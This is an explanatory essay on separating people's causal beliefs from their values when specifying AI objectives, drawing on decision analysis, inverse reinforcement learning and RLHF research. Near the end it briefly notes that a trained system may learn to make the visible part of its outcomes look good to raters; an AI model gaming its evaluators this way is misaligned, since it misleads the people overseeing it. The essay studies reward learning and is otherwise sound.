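# Eliciting people's causal beliefs separately from their values when setting AI objectives

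## How an AI objective mixes beliefs about consequences with values

Developers can find out what people want from an AI system by asking them about their causal beliefs separately from their values. For causal beliefs, developers ask what a person expects to follow from an action and how likely the person thinks it is. For values, they ask how good or bad each outcome would be, whatever caused it. More commonly, developers ask a single question, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, and build the system's objective from the replies. Each reply then reflects both beliefs and values, with no record of how much each contributed.

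An AI objective is the rule that defines success for a system. People can state their wishes loosely, but a computer needs them in exact mathematical form, and much can go wrong in the conversion. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that is meant to drive safely. If an engineer encodes this as always giving way, the car may never make a turn at a busy junction. They recommend designing objectives together with stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, runs or is affected by the system.

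Much of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is trained to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function assigns a score to each state or action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a score can express everything a person might mean by a goal. It defines a goal as a ranking of possible histories from better to worse. The ranking doesn't refer to the environment, which limits the histories an agent can bring about. A reward function that expressed a goal in this sense would contain only values, and the system would have to learn for itself what causes what.

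Reward functions in use rarely reflect values alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that people's beliefs about how best to reach their goals often distort these functions. This can happen when an engineer writes the function by hand. A system rewarded only for final success may take a long time to reach it by chance, so designers commonly add rewards for intermediate steps that they think lead there. It can also happen when developers learn the function from people's judgments. They show people pairs of outputs or of short stretches of behaviour, record which one each person prefers, fit a reward function that scores the preferred options higher, and then train the system to maximise it. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

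Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she picks. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are better for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake. Eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants only because she believes it leads to a terminal one. Every instrumental goal depends on a causal belief, and if that belief is false, the reason for pursuing the goal no longer holds.

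In reinforcement learning, this mixture is called the value function. It gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state onward, so it depends on what happens next, whereas the reward function scores the state itself. Despite its name, the value function is not a statement of anyone's values.

### Splitting a preference in two

Decision theory has a standard formula for taking a preference apart:

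EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The expected utility (EU) of an action is the sum of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome) over all possible outcomes. P(outcome | action) is the probability a person gives to an outcome if the action goes ahead, and U(outcome) is how good or bad the person considers that outcome. P represents the person's causal beliefs and U represents their values. The person should choose the action with the highest EU.

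The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences have this shape if they meet four conditions. First, given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Second, their preferences are not circular. Third, if they prefer an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin-flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin-flip between a banana and chocolate. Fourth, for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one. The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, as with temperature.

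Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended their result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, deriving a person's probabilities and utilities together from their preferences among gambles. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) recount this history in *Decision Analysis in Management Science* and note that many people break the conditions in practice, as Savage himself did when faced with an example by the economist Maurice Allais. The formula is best read as a standard for orderly choice, not as a description of how people choose.

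For example, a platform might choose between demoting angry posts, so that fewer people see them, and leaving them alone. Three users, Ana, Ben and Cara, all value civil discussion at 100 and hostile discussion at 0. They all put the chance of civil discussion at 0.5 if the platform leaves the posts alone, so that option scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each of them.

Ana thinks demotion would raise the chance of civility to 0.8. She also minds that people whose posts are demoted would lose reach, and subtracts 10 points for this. Demotion scores 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 for her, so she votes for it. Ben has the same values as Ana but thinks demotion would leave the chance of civility at 0.5. His score is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so he votes against it. Cara agrees with Ana about what demotion would do, but she subtracts 40 points for the lost reach. Her score is 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40, so she also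 votes against it.

| | Chance of civility if the platform demotes | Cost of lost reach | Score for demoting | Score for leaving | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 10 | 70 | 50 | Demote |
| Ben | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | Leave |
| Cara | 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 50 | Leave |

(The cost belongs to U, since it is something the person minds. Written out in full, Ana's outcomes under demotion are civility with lost reach, worth 90, and hostility with lost reach, worth −10, and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) is again 70.)

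Ben and Cara both vote against demotion, and both give it a score of 40. Suppose the platform then runs a careful trial and proves that demotion raises the chance of civility to 0.8. Ben's score for demotion rises to 70, so he now votes for it. Cara already believed the chance was 0.8, so her score stays at 40. The vote changes from two to one against demotion to two to one in favour, although nobody's values have changed.

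Cara would vote for demotion if engineers found a milder form that did as much for civility but took away less reach. If she subtracted only 15 points for the lost reach, her score would be 65. Ben, before the trial, would still vote against it because he would expect no gain in civility. Stronger evidence could also persuade Cara to accept the original form of demotion. Demotion is worthwhile for a person when the gain in the probability of civility, times 100, exceeds the points they subtract for lost reach. Ana and Ben need a gain of more than 0.1 and Cara needs more than 0.4, so she would vote for demotion if it were proven to raise the chance of civility above 0.9. Separating beliefs from values lets the platform work out how much evidence each person would need, and about what.

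A developer who uses the vote count as the objective loses this information. The system learns from a two-to-one vote that demotion is bad. When the trial results come in, the objective contains no probability to correct, so the developer has to poll everyone again. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If most raters were like Ana, the system would learn to treat demotion as good in itself and would keep demoting posts even in a forum where demotion made people angrier.

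### Where the separation comes from

The practice of recording beliefs and values separately is older than machine learning. It comes from decision analysis, which engineers and business scholars developed in the 1960s to help people with hard choices. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, first used the name in print in 1966. In a 1968 definition reproduced in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Howard Raiffa of Harvard wrote that a person should choose consistently with "personal basic judgments and preferences". Judgments here are beliefs about uncertain events, which Raiffa lists separately from preferences. OR/MS Today's memorial article *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard with policy iteration, a method for finding the best long-run course of action. Reinforcement learning, a part of modern AI, builds directly on this method.

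*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) clearly separates beliefs about consequences from values. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, held that a good environmental decision depends on how likely the various consequences of each option are and how desirable they are, and he proposed a model for each. An "impact model" traces a policy's effects. For air pollution, it would run from the sources of pollution, through the weather, to concentrations in the air and perhaps to human health. A "preference model" then scores those effects. Keeney complained that most formal analysis stopped after the impact model and left officials to weigh the results in their heads. A developer who trains an AI system on ratings, by contrast, collects the final verdicts without writing down either model.

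Keeney also expected the preference model to help with disputes. One group might give up every fish in a stream for an additional 1,000-megawatt power plant, while another group would not give up one per cent of them. An analyst who has written out each group's utilities can see where the groups agree and disagree, and may find an option they all like.

Analysts often score something easier to measure than what people care about. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, define a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Emission levels, for example, can stand in for illness. One of the studies that Keeney surveyed, on where to put nuclear power stations along the New England coast, used four proxies, including the number of people living within fifteen miles and the temperature of the discharged cooling water. Hardly anyone cares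 about water temperature for its own sake. To say how bad a warmer discharge would be, a person has to guess what it does to the fish, so the answer to what looks like a question purely about values also depends on a causal belief. A later section covers experiments on how well people make such guesses.

AI objectives often use proxies. Shen and colleagues describe health-care algorithms that predict what a patient will cost and use the prediction to measure how ill the patient is. Even if the cost predictions are unbiased, the algorithm can rate patients from minority groups as less ill than they are, because these groups have less access to care and so less money is spent on them. The belief that cost tracks illness is built into the objective, so predicting cost more accurately can't correct it.

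One remedy is to keep asking why a measure matters. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports doing this at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering consultancy whose managers wanted to set out their values apart from any particular decision, partly to examine their differences of opinion. In 1972 the firm had measured its overseas presence by how many of the available centres of work it covered. Two years later its planning committee concluded that the main reasons for going abroad were to reduce the effect of a recession in the United States and to take up current opportunities. Because coverage was only a means to these ends, the committee replaced it with the size of the foreign business relative to the American one, which is still a proxy but a closer one. Cara could likewise be asked why she minds lost reach. If she thinks everyone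 deserves a hearing, her 40 is a value. But if she expects small charities to lose donors, the 40 includes another causal belief, and evidence about donations might change it.

These beliefs form chains, and a single probability does not show where in the chain two people disagree. A causal map can show this, because it is a diagram of what a person or group thinks causes what, drawn as variables joined by arrows. Ana's might run from demotion to fewer people seeing angry posts, then to fewer angry replies, and then to civil discussion. Ben might accept all of those arrows and add another, from demotion to resentment among the people whose posts are demoted, who then post more. The gap between 0.8 and 0.5 would then come from that one arrow, which the platform can test. Decision analysts use a similar diagram, the influence diagram, which shows the decision and the person's values alongside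 the uncertain quantities. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes a chapter on building one in stages, starting from the attributes that the person values.

### What would make an objective better

Whether separate elicitation gives a better objective depends on what "better" means, and there are at least three things it could mean.

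It could mean that the objective serves people's terminal goals, which are the things they want for their own sake. The test is whether people get more of those things, and their approval of the system's individual actions is only indirect evidence of that. Alice might be content with an assistant that served her vegetables every night, but she would be better off with one that understood that she wanted to be healthy and would have liked ice cream.

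An objective could also be better because it stays usable when new facts emerge. If the platform has stored Ben's probabilities and utilities separately, it only has to change one probability after the trial, from 0.5 to 0.8, and can keep everything else he said. If it has stored only his vote, it is left with a vote he would no longer cast. Storing the two separately matters more the longer a system stays in use and the faster its surroundings change.

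A better objective might also show which disagreements evidence can settle. Ana and Ben disagree about the effect of demotion, which they could investigate together. Ana and Cara differ in their values, so they would have to negotiate unless the effect is much larger than either expects. A platform that can tell which kind of dispute it faces can also judge whether a trial is worth paying for, a calculation that decision analysts call the value of information.

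An objective can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Suppose Ben is right that demotion does nothing. A platform may have carefully recorded everyone's beliefs and values, including who disagrees with whom, but if it acts for Ana on her own estimate of 0.8, she loses 10 points with no gain in civility. To serve her terminal goals, the platform would have to keep her values and overrule her belief, which she may not allow.

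## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

A platform that has kept only its users' votes might try to infer their beliefs and values from those votes. Economists have inferred what people want from what they choose since the 1930s. AI researchers began doing the same in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes an obstacle they share, the identification problem. Different explanations can predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour can't show which one is right.

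Ben and Cara, the two forum users who vote against demoting angry posts, are a small case of it. Both score demotion 10 points below leaving the posts alone, Ben because he expects no gain in civility and Cara because she minds the lost reach so much. One vote from each can't tell them apart. Repeated votes might seem to help, since people don't always pick the option they score higher, and how often they stray could carry information. Researchers usually model this noise with a formula in which σ stands for how erratic the person is:

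probability of voting to demote = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / σ))

The gap is the score for demoting minus the score for leaving. If σ is 10, Ben and Cara each vote to demote 27 per cent of the time. A thousand votes from each would show the size of the gap, but not how much of it comes from beliefs and how much from values. For example, someone who doesn't mind lost reach but thinks demotion would lower the chance of civility by 0.1 would also vote to demote 27 per cent of the time.

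We can't even infer from people's votes which outcome they want. A user might enjoy hostile discussion, valuing it at 100 and civil discussion at 0. This user thinks demotion makes people angrier, raising the chance of hostility from 0.5 to 0.8, and subtracts 10 points for lost reach. Demotion then scores 70 and not demoting scores 50, the same scores as for Ana, who wants civility and expects demotion to produce it.

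Asking about more options is of limited help, because each new option adds a belief that the platform has to work out. If the platform offered a milder form of demotion that took away half as much reach, Ben's gap would be −5 and Cara's would be +10, provided each thought the milder form worked as well as the original. But the platform doesn't know whether they think so. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in the general case. For a person who faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, while the person's rewards, patience and beliefs about where each action leads come to more than 300 unknowns.

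Researchers have drawn wrong, or at least hasty, conclusions by inferring values from choices alone. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a widespread preference for fairness. Manski imagines some players who want as much money as possible and others who care equally about both players' payoffs, and gives each group three possible expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $12 to divide, the selfish players offer $3, $6 or $6 under the three expectations, and the fair-minded ones offer $6, $6 or $8. Four of the six types therefore offer exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish.

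### When an outcome is worth more in some circumstances

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, but the probabilities are unique only because Savage assumed that an outcome is worth the same whichever state of the world is the true one. Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $100 if there is a drought. The farmer may think rain and drought equally likely and find money equally useful in both. Or the farmer may give drought a probability of 1/3 and rain 2/3, and find money twice as useful in a drought.

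The same substitution works for any set of bets. If state s has probability P(s) and outcome x has utility U(x, s) in that state, the state contributes P(s) × U(x, s) to a bet's expected utility. We can replace P(s) with another non-zero probability Q(s), and U(x, s) with P(s) × U(x, s) / Q(s), without changing this product. Every bet then keeps the same expected utility, and the person makes the same choices. So if utility can depend on the state, preferences among bets are consistent with any probabilities that rule out the same states as P.

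Economists who worked on this problem needed evidence beyond ordinary bets on events outside a person's control. In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind obtained unique probabilities by also using people's preferences in hypothetical cases where the probabilities of the states are given. Jacques Drèze used situations in which people can influence which state comes about.

How much people value or dread many of the outcomes that AI systems deal with can depend on what is true. A person who switches off a health app's alerts may think illness is unlikely, or may think it is quite likely and dread an alert most if it is correct. A developer who concludes from this choice that the person thinks the risk is low would be guessing.

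If utilities don't vary with the state, choices can in principle reveal both beliefs and utilities. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves a result of this kind. An observer first offers choices between outcomes that are the same in every state. Beliefs don't affect these choices, so the observer can learn the utilities from them. The observer then offers bets whose payoffs differ between states and infers the beliefs from the person's choices. The proof assumes that the observer knows how often the person would choose each option from every possible pair.

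Real data are much thinner. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated a realistic number of choices and found that they showed very little about beliefs or utilities, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other. For the same total number of choices, including gambles with stated probabilities, like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 per cent, even though such gambles leave no beliefs to infer and so ought to fix the utilities. Helzner leaves open whether better-designed gambles would narrow it further.

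### When people also make mistakes

So far Ben, Cara and the farmer have acted sensibly on their own beliefs, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes false beliefs, along with biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

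Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and some strange explanations fit that behavior. She may want nothing and eat vegetables mechanically. She may want only to perform each action she performs, and succeed every time. Or she may want to avoid each of those actions, and fail every time. Watching her in more situations would not rule out any of these explanations, because all three fit whatever she does.

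Scientists' preference for simple explanations does not rule out a perfectly self-defeating Alice, even though she seems far from simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function yields the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each of the strange explanations consists of that program and a few extra lines, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Any sensible account of Alice also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which her wants and her planner are both reversed.

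The argument holds even if the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation. It puts no limits on the planner, and it needs a programming language that can briefly express steps such as "reverse the sign". It remains a conjecture that the true account of a person is more complicated than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture by pointing to how much detail a model of human error needs. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and a full model would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, preferring simpler accounts can't distinguish the true account from its mirror image.

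Nobody seriously believes that Alice is perfectly self-defeating. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others err, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An AI developer has to add such assumptions too, so in practice it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does.

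### Assuming one half to find the other

Economists most often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which leaves only values to infer. In the forum example, the platform's trial later shows that the true gain from demotion is 0.3. A researcher who assumes Ben believes this, and sees from his votes that his gap is −10, will wrongly calculate that he, like Cara, subtracts 40 points for lost reach. The platform would then look for a milder form of demotion, when Ben only needed the result of the trial.

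Even when a person's beliefs are correct, their choices don't determine their reward function. Rawat and Rust note that one can always fit behaviour perfectly by rewarding each action according to how often the person takes it. Such a reward function implies that Alice values vegetables for their own sake, and it can predict her behaviour wrongly once circumstances change. Researchers commonly avoid this problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". Observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough also determines the rewards, up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops methods for choosing the environments so that the observer needs as few demonstrations as possible. These results assume that the person understands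 how each environment works, so someone who held the same false belief about both would mislead the observer.

One can also do the reverse and assume values to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believe about their chances after serving in each direction, reasonably assuming that they want to win the game. When values are known, random slips in people's choices can help reveal their beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) examines experiments in which people judge which of two cages a sample of balls came from. A person who never slips will name the same cage whether they think it 60 or 90 per cent likely, so their answers fit a range of beliefs. If a person slips more often in close cases, the frequency of their slips shows how close each case seemed to them. Ben's and Cara's slips can't be used this way, because their values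 are also unknown.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a working system based on this principle. The system infers a person's beliefs about cause and effect from their actions in tasks with known rewards, by finding the beliefs that would make those actions nearly optimal. It can then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. One training task is not enough, because any action could be explained by a belief that it leads straight to the goal. Training on several tasks with different goals rules out that explanation.

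Reddy and colleagues tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often, and the system inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then adjusted their controls so that the craft went where they seemed to expect. With this help, their rate of successful landings rose significantly. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.75 without help.

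The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know how a system works and still plan with a simplified picture of it, because the full one is too much to compute. The method also depends on tasks with known rewards, which a game provides but a dispute about angry posts does not. In a simulated test, a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

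Estimating beliefs and values together requires a further assumption to separate them. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) assume that the person's picture of the world is probably accurate, with a setting for how strongly to assume it. Their programs learned simulated robot control better than earlier methods did. The approach is less impressive as a way of separating beliefs from values, and they claim only that the assumption eases the problem "to some extent". They explain that without it, nobody can distinguish a person who finds an outcome very rewarding from one who is too optimistic about reaching it. A strong setting would again push Ben's estimate towards Cara's.

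*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) goes further in principle. It studies people who decide how much attention to pay before they choose, and shows that a researcher who has worked out their utilities can infer even mistaken beliefs from their choices. The method uses observed factors that each affect only one part of the model. On the forum, this would mean finding something that changed how much Cara minds lost reach without changing what she expects demotion to do. If the researcher starts out knowing nothing about the beliefs, the method recovers one of the utilities only in part.

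Some purposes don't require a full separation. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about new circumstances hold under every explanation that fits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems. It assumes that an observer can only partly recover a system's picture of the world, and examines what range of actions remains possible. A platform would need to tell Ben and Cara apart to learn what would change their minds, but not to forecast next week's vote on the same question.

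### Asking people what they expect

Manski finds it implausible that people generally know the true probabilities, since they would have to solve the same problems that economists struggle with. For example, students deciding how long to stay in education have to estimate how much it will add to their earnings, and labour economists who study this question disagree about the answer. Manski therefore recommends that surveys ask people what percentage chance they give to an event, and that researchers combine the answers with data on choices.

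For the forum, the platform would ask each user how likely civil discussion is if it demotes angry posts and if it doesn't. Ben would say 50 per cent both times, and Cara would say 80 and 50. Combined with the 100 points each gives to civility, these answers would let the platform infer something about their other values from a single vote. Ben's vote against demotion shows that he subtracts more than 0 points for lost reach, and Cara's shows that she subtracts more than 30.

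Researchers have tested this approach on contraception because the choice depends heavily on what a woman expects each method to do. Delavande (2005), in *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, asked women how likely they thought pregnancy, side effects and other outcomes were with each method, and combined their answers with data on the methods they used. The women's expectations were accurate on average but varied widely among them. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, report that using these individual expectations, instead of assuming that all the women held the same accurate ones, changed the estimates of what they cared about.

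A study of school choice by Kapor and colleagues shows that assuming people's beliefs are accurate can reverse a policy conclusion (Koşar and O'Dea also describe the study). A school district in the United States used an assignment system that rewarded parents for listing schools strategically, based on their child's chances at each. The researchers asked parents what they thought those chances were, and used a model that allowed for mistaken beliefs. They found that switching to a system in which parents gain nothing by listing strategically would make families better off. A planner who assumed that parents knew the true chances would have concluded that the switch would make families worse off.

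### Whether to believe the answers

People can state their beliefs carelessly. Koşar and O'Dea note that survey answers cluster at 0, 50 and 100 per cent, and that a 50 may be a rounded estimate or may mean the person has no idea. Ben's 50 per cent could be either. If he has no idea, the platform should not record him as believing that demotion does nothing. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities, which would at least distinguish a rounded estimate from having no idea.

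People may also make up an answer because someone has asked for one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values, and they doubt that a person's account of their own rationality can settle what the person wants. Asking Ben for the chance of civility asks less of him than asking how rational he is, but he might still make up an answer.

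One way to test whether stated beliefs are connected to choices is to see whether choices change when beliefs do. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2020), in *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception*, surveyed women in Mozambique who did not want to become pregnant within two years. The women tended to underestimate their chance of pregnancy without contraception. The researchers used the women's stated beliefs and choices to build a model. It predicted that raising these estimates by 25 percentage points would increase contraceptive use by 4.9 points among the women whose estimates were too low, while removing all costs, waiting times and doubts about supply would add only 1.1 points across the whole group. During the survey, the researchers told women that 17 out of 20 women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. The women raised their estimates, and among those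 not using contraception, the intention to use it in future rose by 8.2 points. Miller and colleagues found these results remarkably consistent with their model. This is good evidence that the stated beliefs had some connection with decisions, although the experiment measured only intentions, and women who had just heard the figure from an interviewer may have felt some pressure to respond to it.

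Strategic answers are a greater danger for an AI developer than for these researchers. A woman in Mozambique had little to gain by misstating her chance of pregnancy to an interviewer, but users who know that their answers will shape a platform's objective have a reason to exaggerate. Cara might claim that demotion would make the forum angrier, because a prediction of harm sounds more persuasive than a dislike of lost reach. The platform would then wrongly expect a trial to win her over. Paying people for accurate forecasts could discourage this, but only if someone will eventually observe the outcome and the payment outweighs what they would gain by misleading the platform. Payment also brings back the farmer's problem, because a person who values money more in some states than in others does best by misstating their forecast.

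## Reward learning that mistakes means for ends

A vote records only what someone chose. In RLHF, people compare short clips of a system's behaviour or answers from a chatbot. Clips show outcomes as well as actions, so comparing them can reveal more about people's values than votes can. But a clip ends before most consequences of the behaviour occur, so a person who cares about those consequences has to guess what they will be. If the developers' formula doesn't account for this guess, the system learns it as part of what the person wants.

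### From clips to a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the usual procedure. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers fitted the reward function and trained the system as the answers came in, so there were always new clips to compare.

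Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the rewards in it. To link these scores to the contractors' answers, they used the formula for Ben's and Cara's votes, with σ set to 1 and the difference between the two clips' scores as the gap. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A program then looked for the rewards that made the contractors' answers most probable, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a contractor had answered at random.

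### Three ways to score a clip

People may not score clips by adding up the rewards in them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three possible scores. For a clip that passes through states s0, s1 and so on up to sT, with actions a0, a1 and so on between them, the scores are:

partial return = r(s0, a0) + … + r(sT−1, aT−1)

cumulative advantage = A(s0, a0) + … + A(sT−1, aT−1)

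bootstrapped return = r(s0, a0) + … + r(sT−1, aT−1) + V(sT)

Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which sums the rewards within a clip and excludes anything that happens afterward. By this measure, a chess player who cares only about winning would be indifferent between a clip in which they capture the opponent's queen and one in which they lose their own, if neither clip reaches the end of the game.

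The cumulative advantage measures how good each action was. A(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, minus the total from acting as well as possible throughout. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage.

The bootstrapped return adds V(sT), the person's estimate of the reward still to come from the state where the clip ends. This estimate depends on the person's causal beliefs and can be wrong.

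Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot on a grid. A person wants it to reach a treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells with the treasure in cell 7. Reaching the treasure is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4. The partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so it predicts that everyone will prefer A. The bootstrapped return depends on what the person believes about the edges:

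| Belief about the edges | Steps still needed after A | Score of A | Steps still needed after B | Score of B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are walls | 6 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| The grid wraps around | 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

The cumulative advantage predicts the same two choices. As long as each step does what the person expected, it equals the bootstrapped return minus V at the starting state, and both clips start in cell 2, so the same amount is subtracted from each. The formulas differ in what a system learns from the choices of someone who believes in wrapping.

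Suppose the system's map shows that the edges are walls. If the system uses the partial return, it can explain the person's repeated preference for clips that head for the left edge only by putting reward there. If it uses the cumulative advantage, it assumes that the person also knows about the walls. Going left would then be a bad way to reach the treasure, so the system again infers that the person wants something on the left. If it uses the bootstrapped return, it can fit two separate functions to the choices, giving the left edge a high V and leaving the reward at the treasure. It can then set V aside and plan a route using the person's reward function and its own, more accurate map.

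The system can separate the two functions because some pairs of clips end in the same cell. If both clips end in cell 4, the person expects the same future after each, so V cancels out. If they prefer the clip that reached cell 4 in two steps to the one that took four, their choice reflects only their dislike of the extra steps.

### Recovering goals from people with false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences among complete futures, including gambles between futures. The second is that the person prefers the clip whose imagined continuation they would rather have. They imagine every continuation using the same beliefs about how the system will behave and how the world works, and those beliefs can be false.

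Their Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some reward function and value function together reproduce all of the person's choices between clips when the clips are compared by their bootstrapped returns. Second, in any such pair, the reward function ranks complete futures as the person does. In the proof, the person's beliefs affect the recovered rewards only by shifting them all by the same amount, which is the average reward per step that the person expects. This shift doesn't change which future is best.

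This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any behaviour fits any reward function, because the second axiom strictly limits how people turn wants into choices, while their proof allows any way of turning wants into actions. The axiom also requires the person to expect a clip's effects to fade eventually, so that the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where the clip ended. Taken literally, this excludes anyone who thinks a clip ends in permanent damage.

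To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. One knows that the edges are walls. The other thinks the grid wraps around, and so puts a high V on all the corners. Each compared pairs of short random walks. After about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error in the learned rewards had fallen to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system had recovered the same goal from both people. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one person would need 12 to 21 hours to make that many comparisons, and this grid has only 25 squares. But the experiment treated each square separately and deliberately left out comparisons between clips that end in the same square, which are the most informative. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same square, and slower when the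 differences in V were larger.

The simulated people followed the bootstrapped formula exactly, and real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy therefore work out whether each formula would recover the right goals, given unlimited data, if people used any of the three scores:

| How people score clips | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
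|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped formula is never worse than the others, but it fails if people use the cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around might watch the robot push against the left edge and go nowhere. If they judge the move by what they believe it does, they will approve of it, and all three formulas will lead the system to value pushing against the wall.

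Marklund and Van Roy name further limits of their model. It gives the person one fixed picture of the world, with no uncertainty and no learning from the clips. It assumes the person can see everything their rewards depend on, but in practice a system may learn to make the visible part look good. It also assumes people can tell from a clip, at least to some extent, whether their goals are being met.

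### Evidence on how people judge clips

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) is the main source for the cumulative advantage, which it calls regret with the sign reversed. In tests with human preferences, it found that this score outperformed the partial return, and that changes in V over a clip carry information about people's preferences that the partial return misses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the same is true of language models, because people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it is likely to lead.

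These findings count against the partial return, but they don't show whether people use the cumulative advantage or the bootstrapped return. To find out, researchers could ask a chess player to compare a clip of clumsy moves in a winning position with a clip of brilliant moves in a losing one. The bootstrapped return favours the first clip, while the cumulative advantage favours the second. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that adding a term for the starting state would let their model cover a version of regret too.

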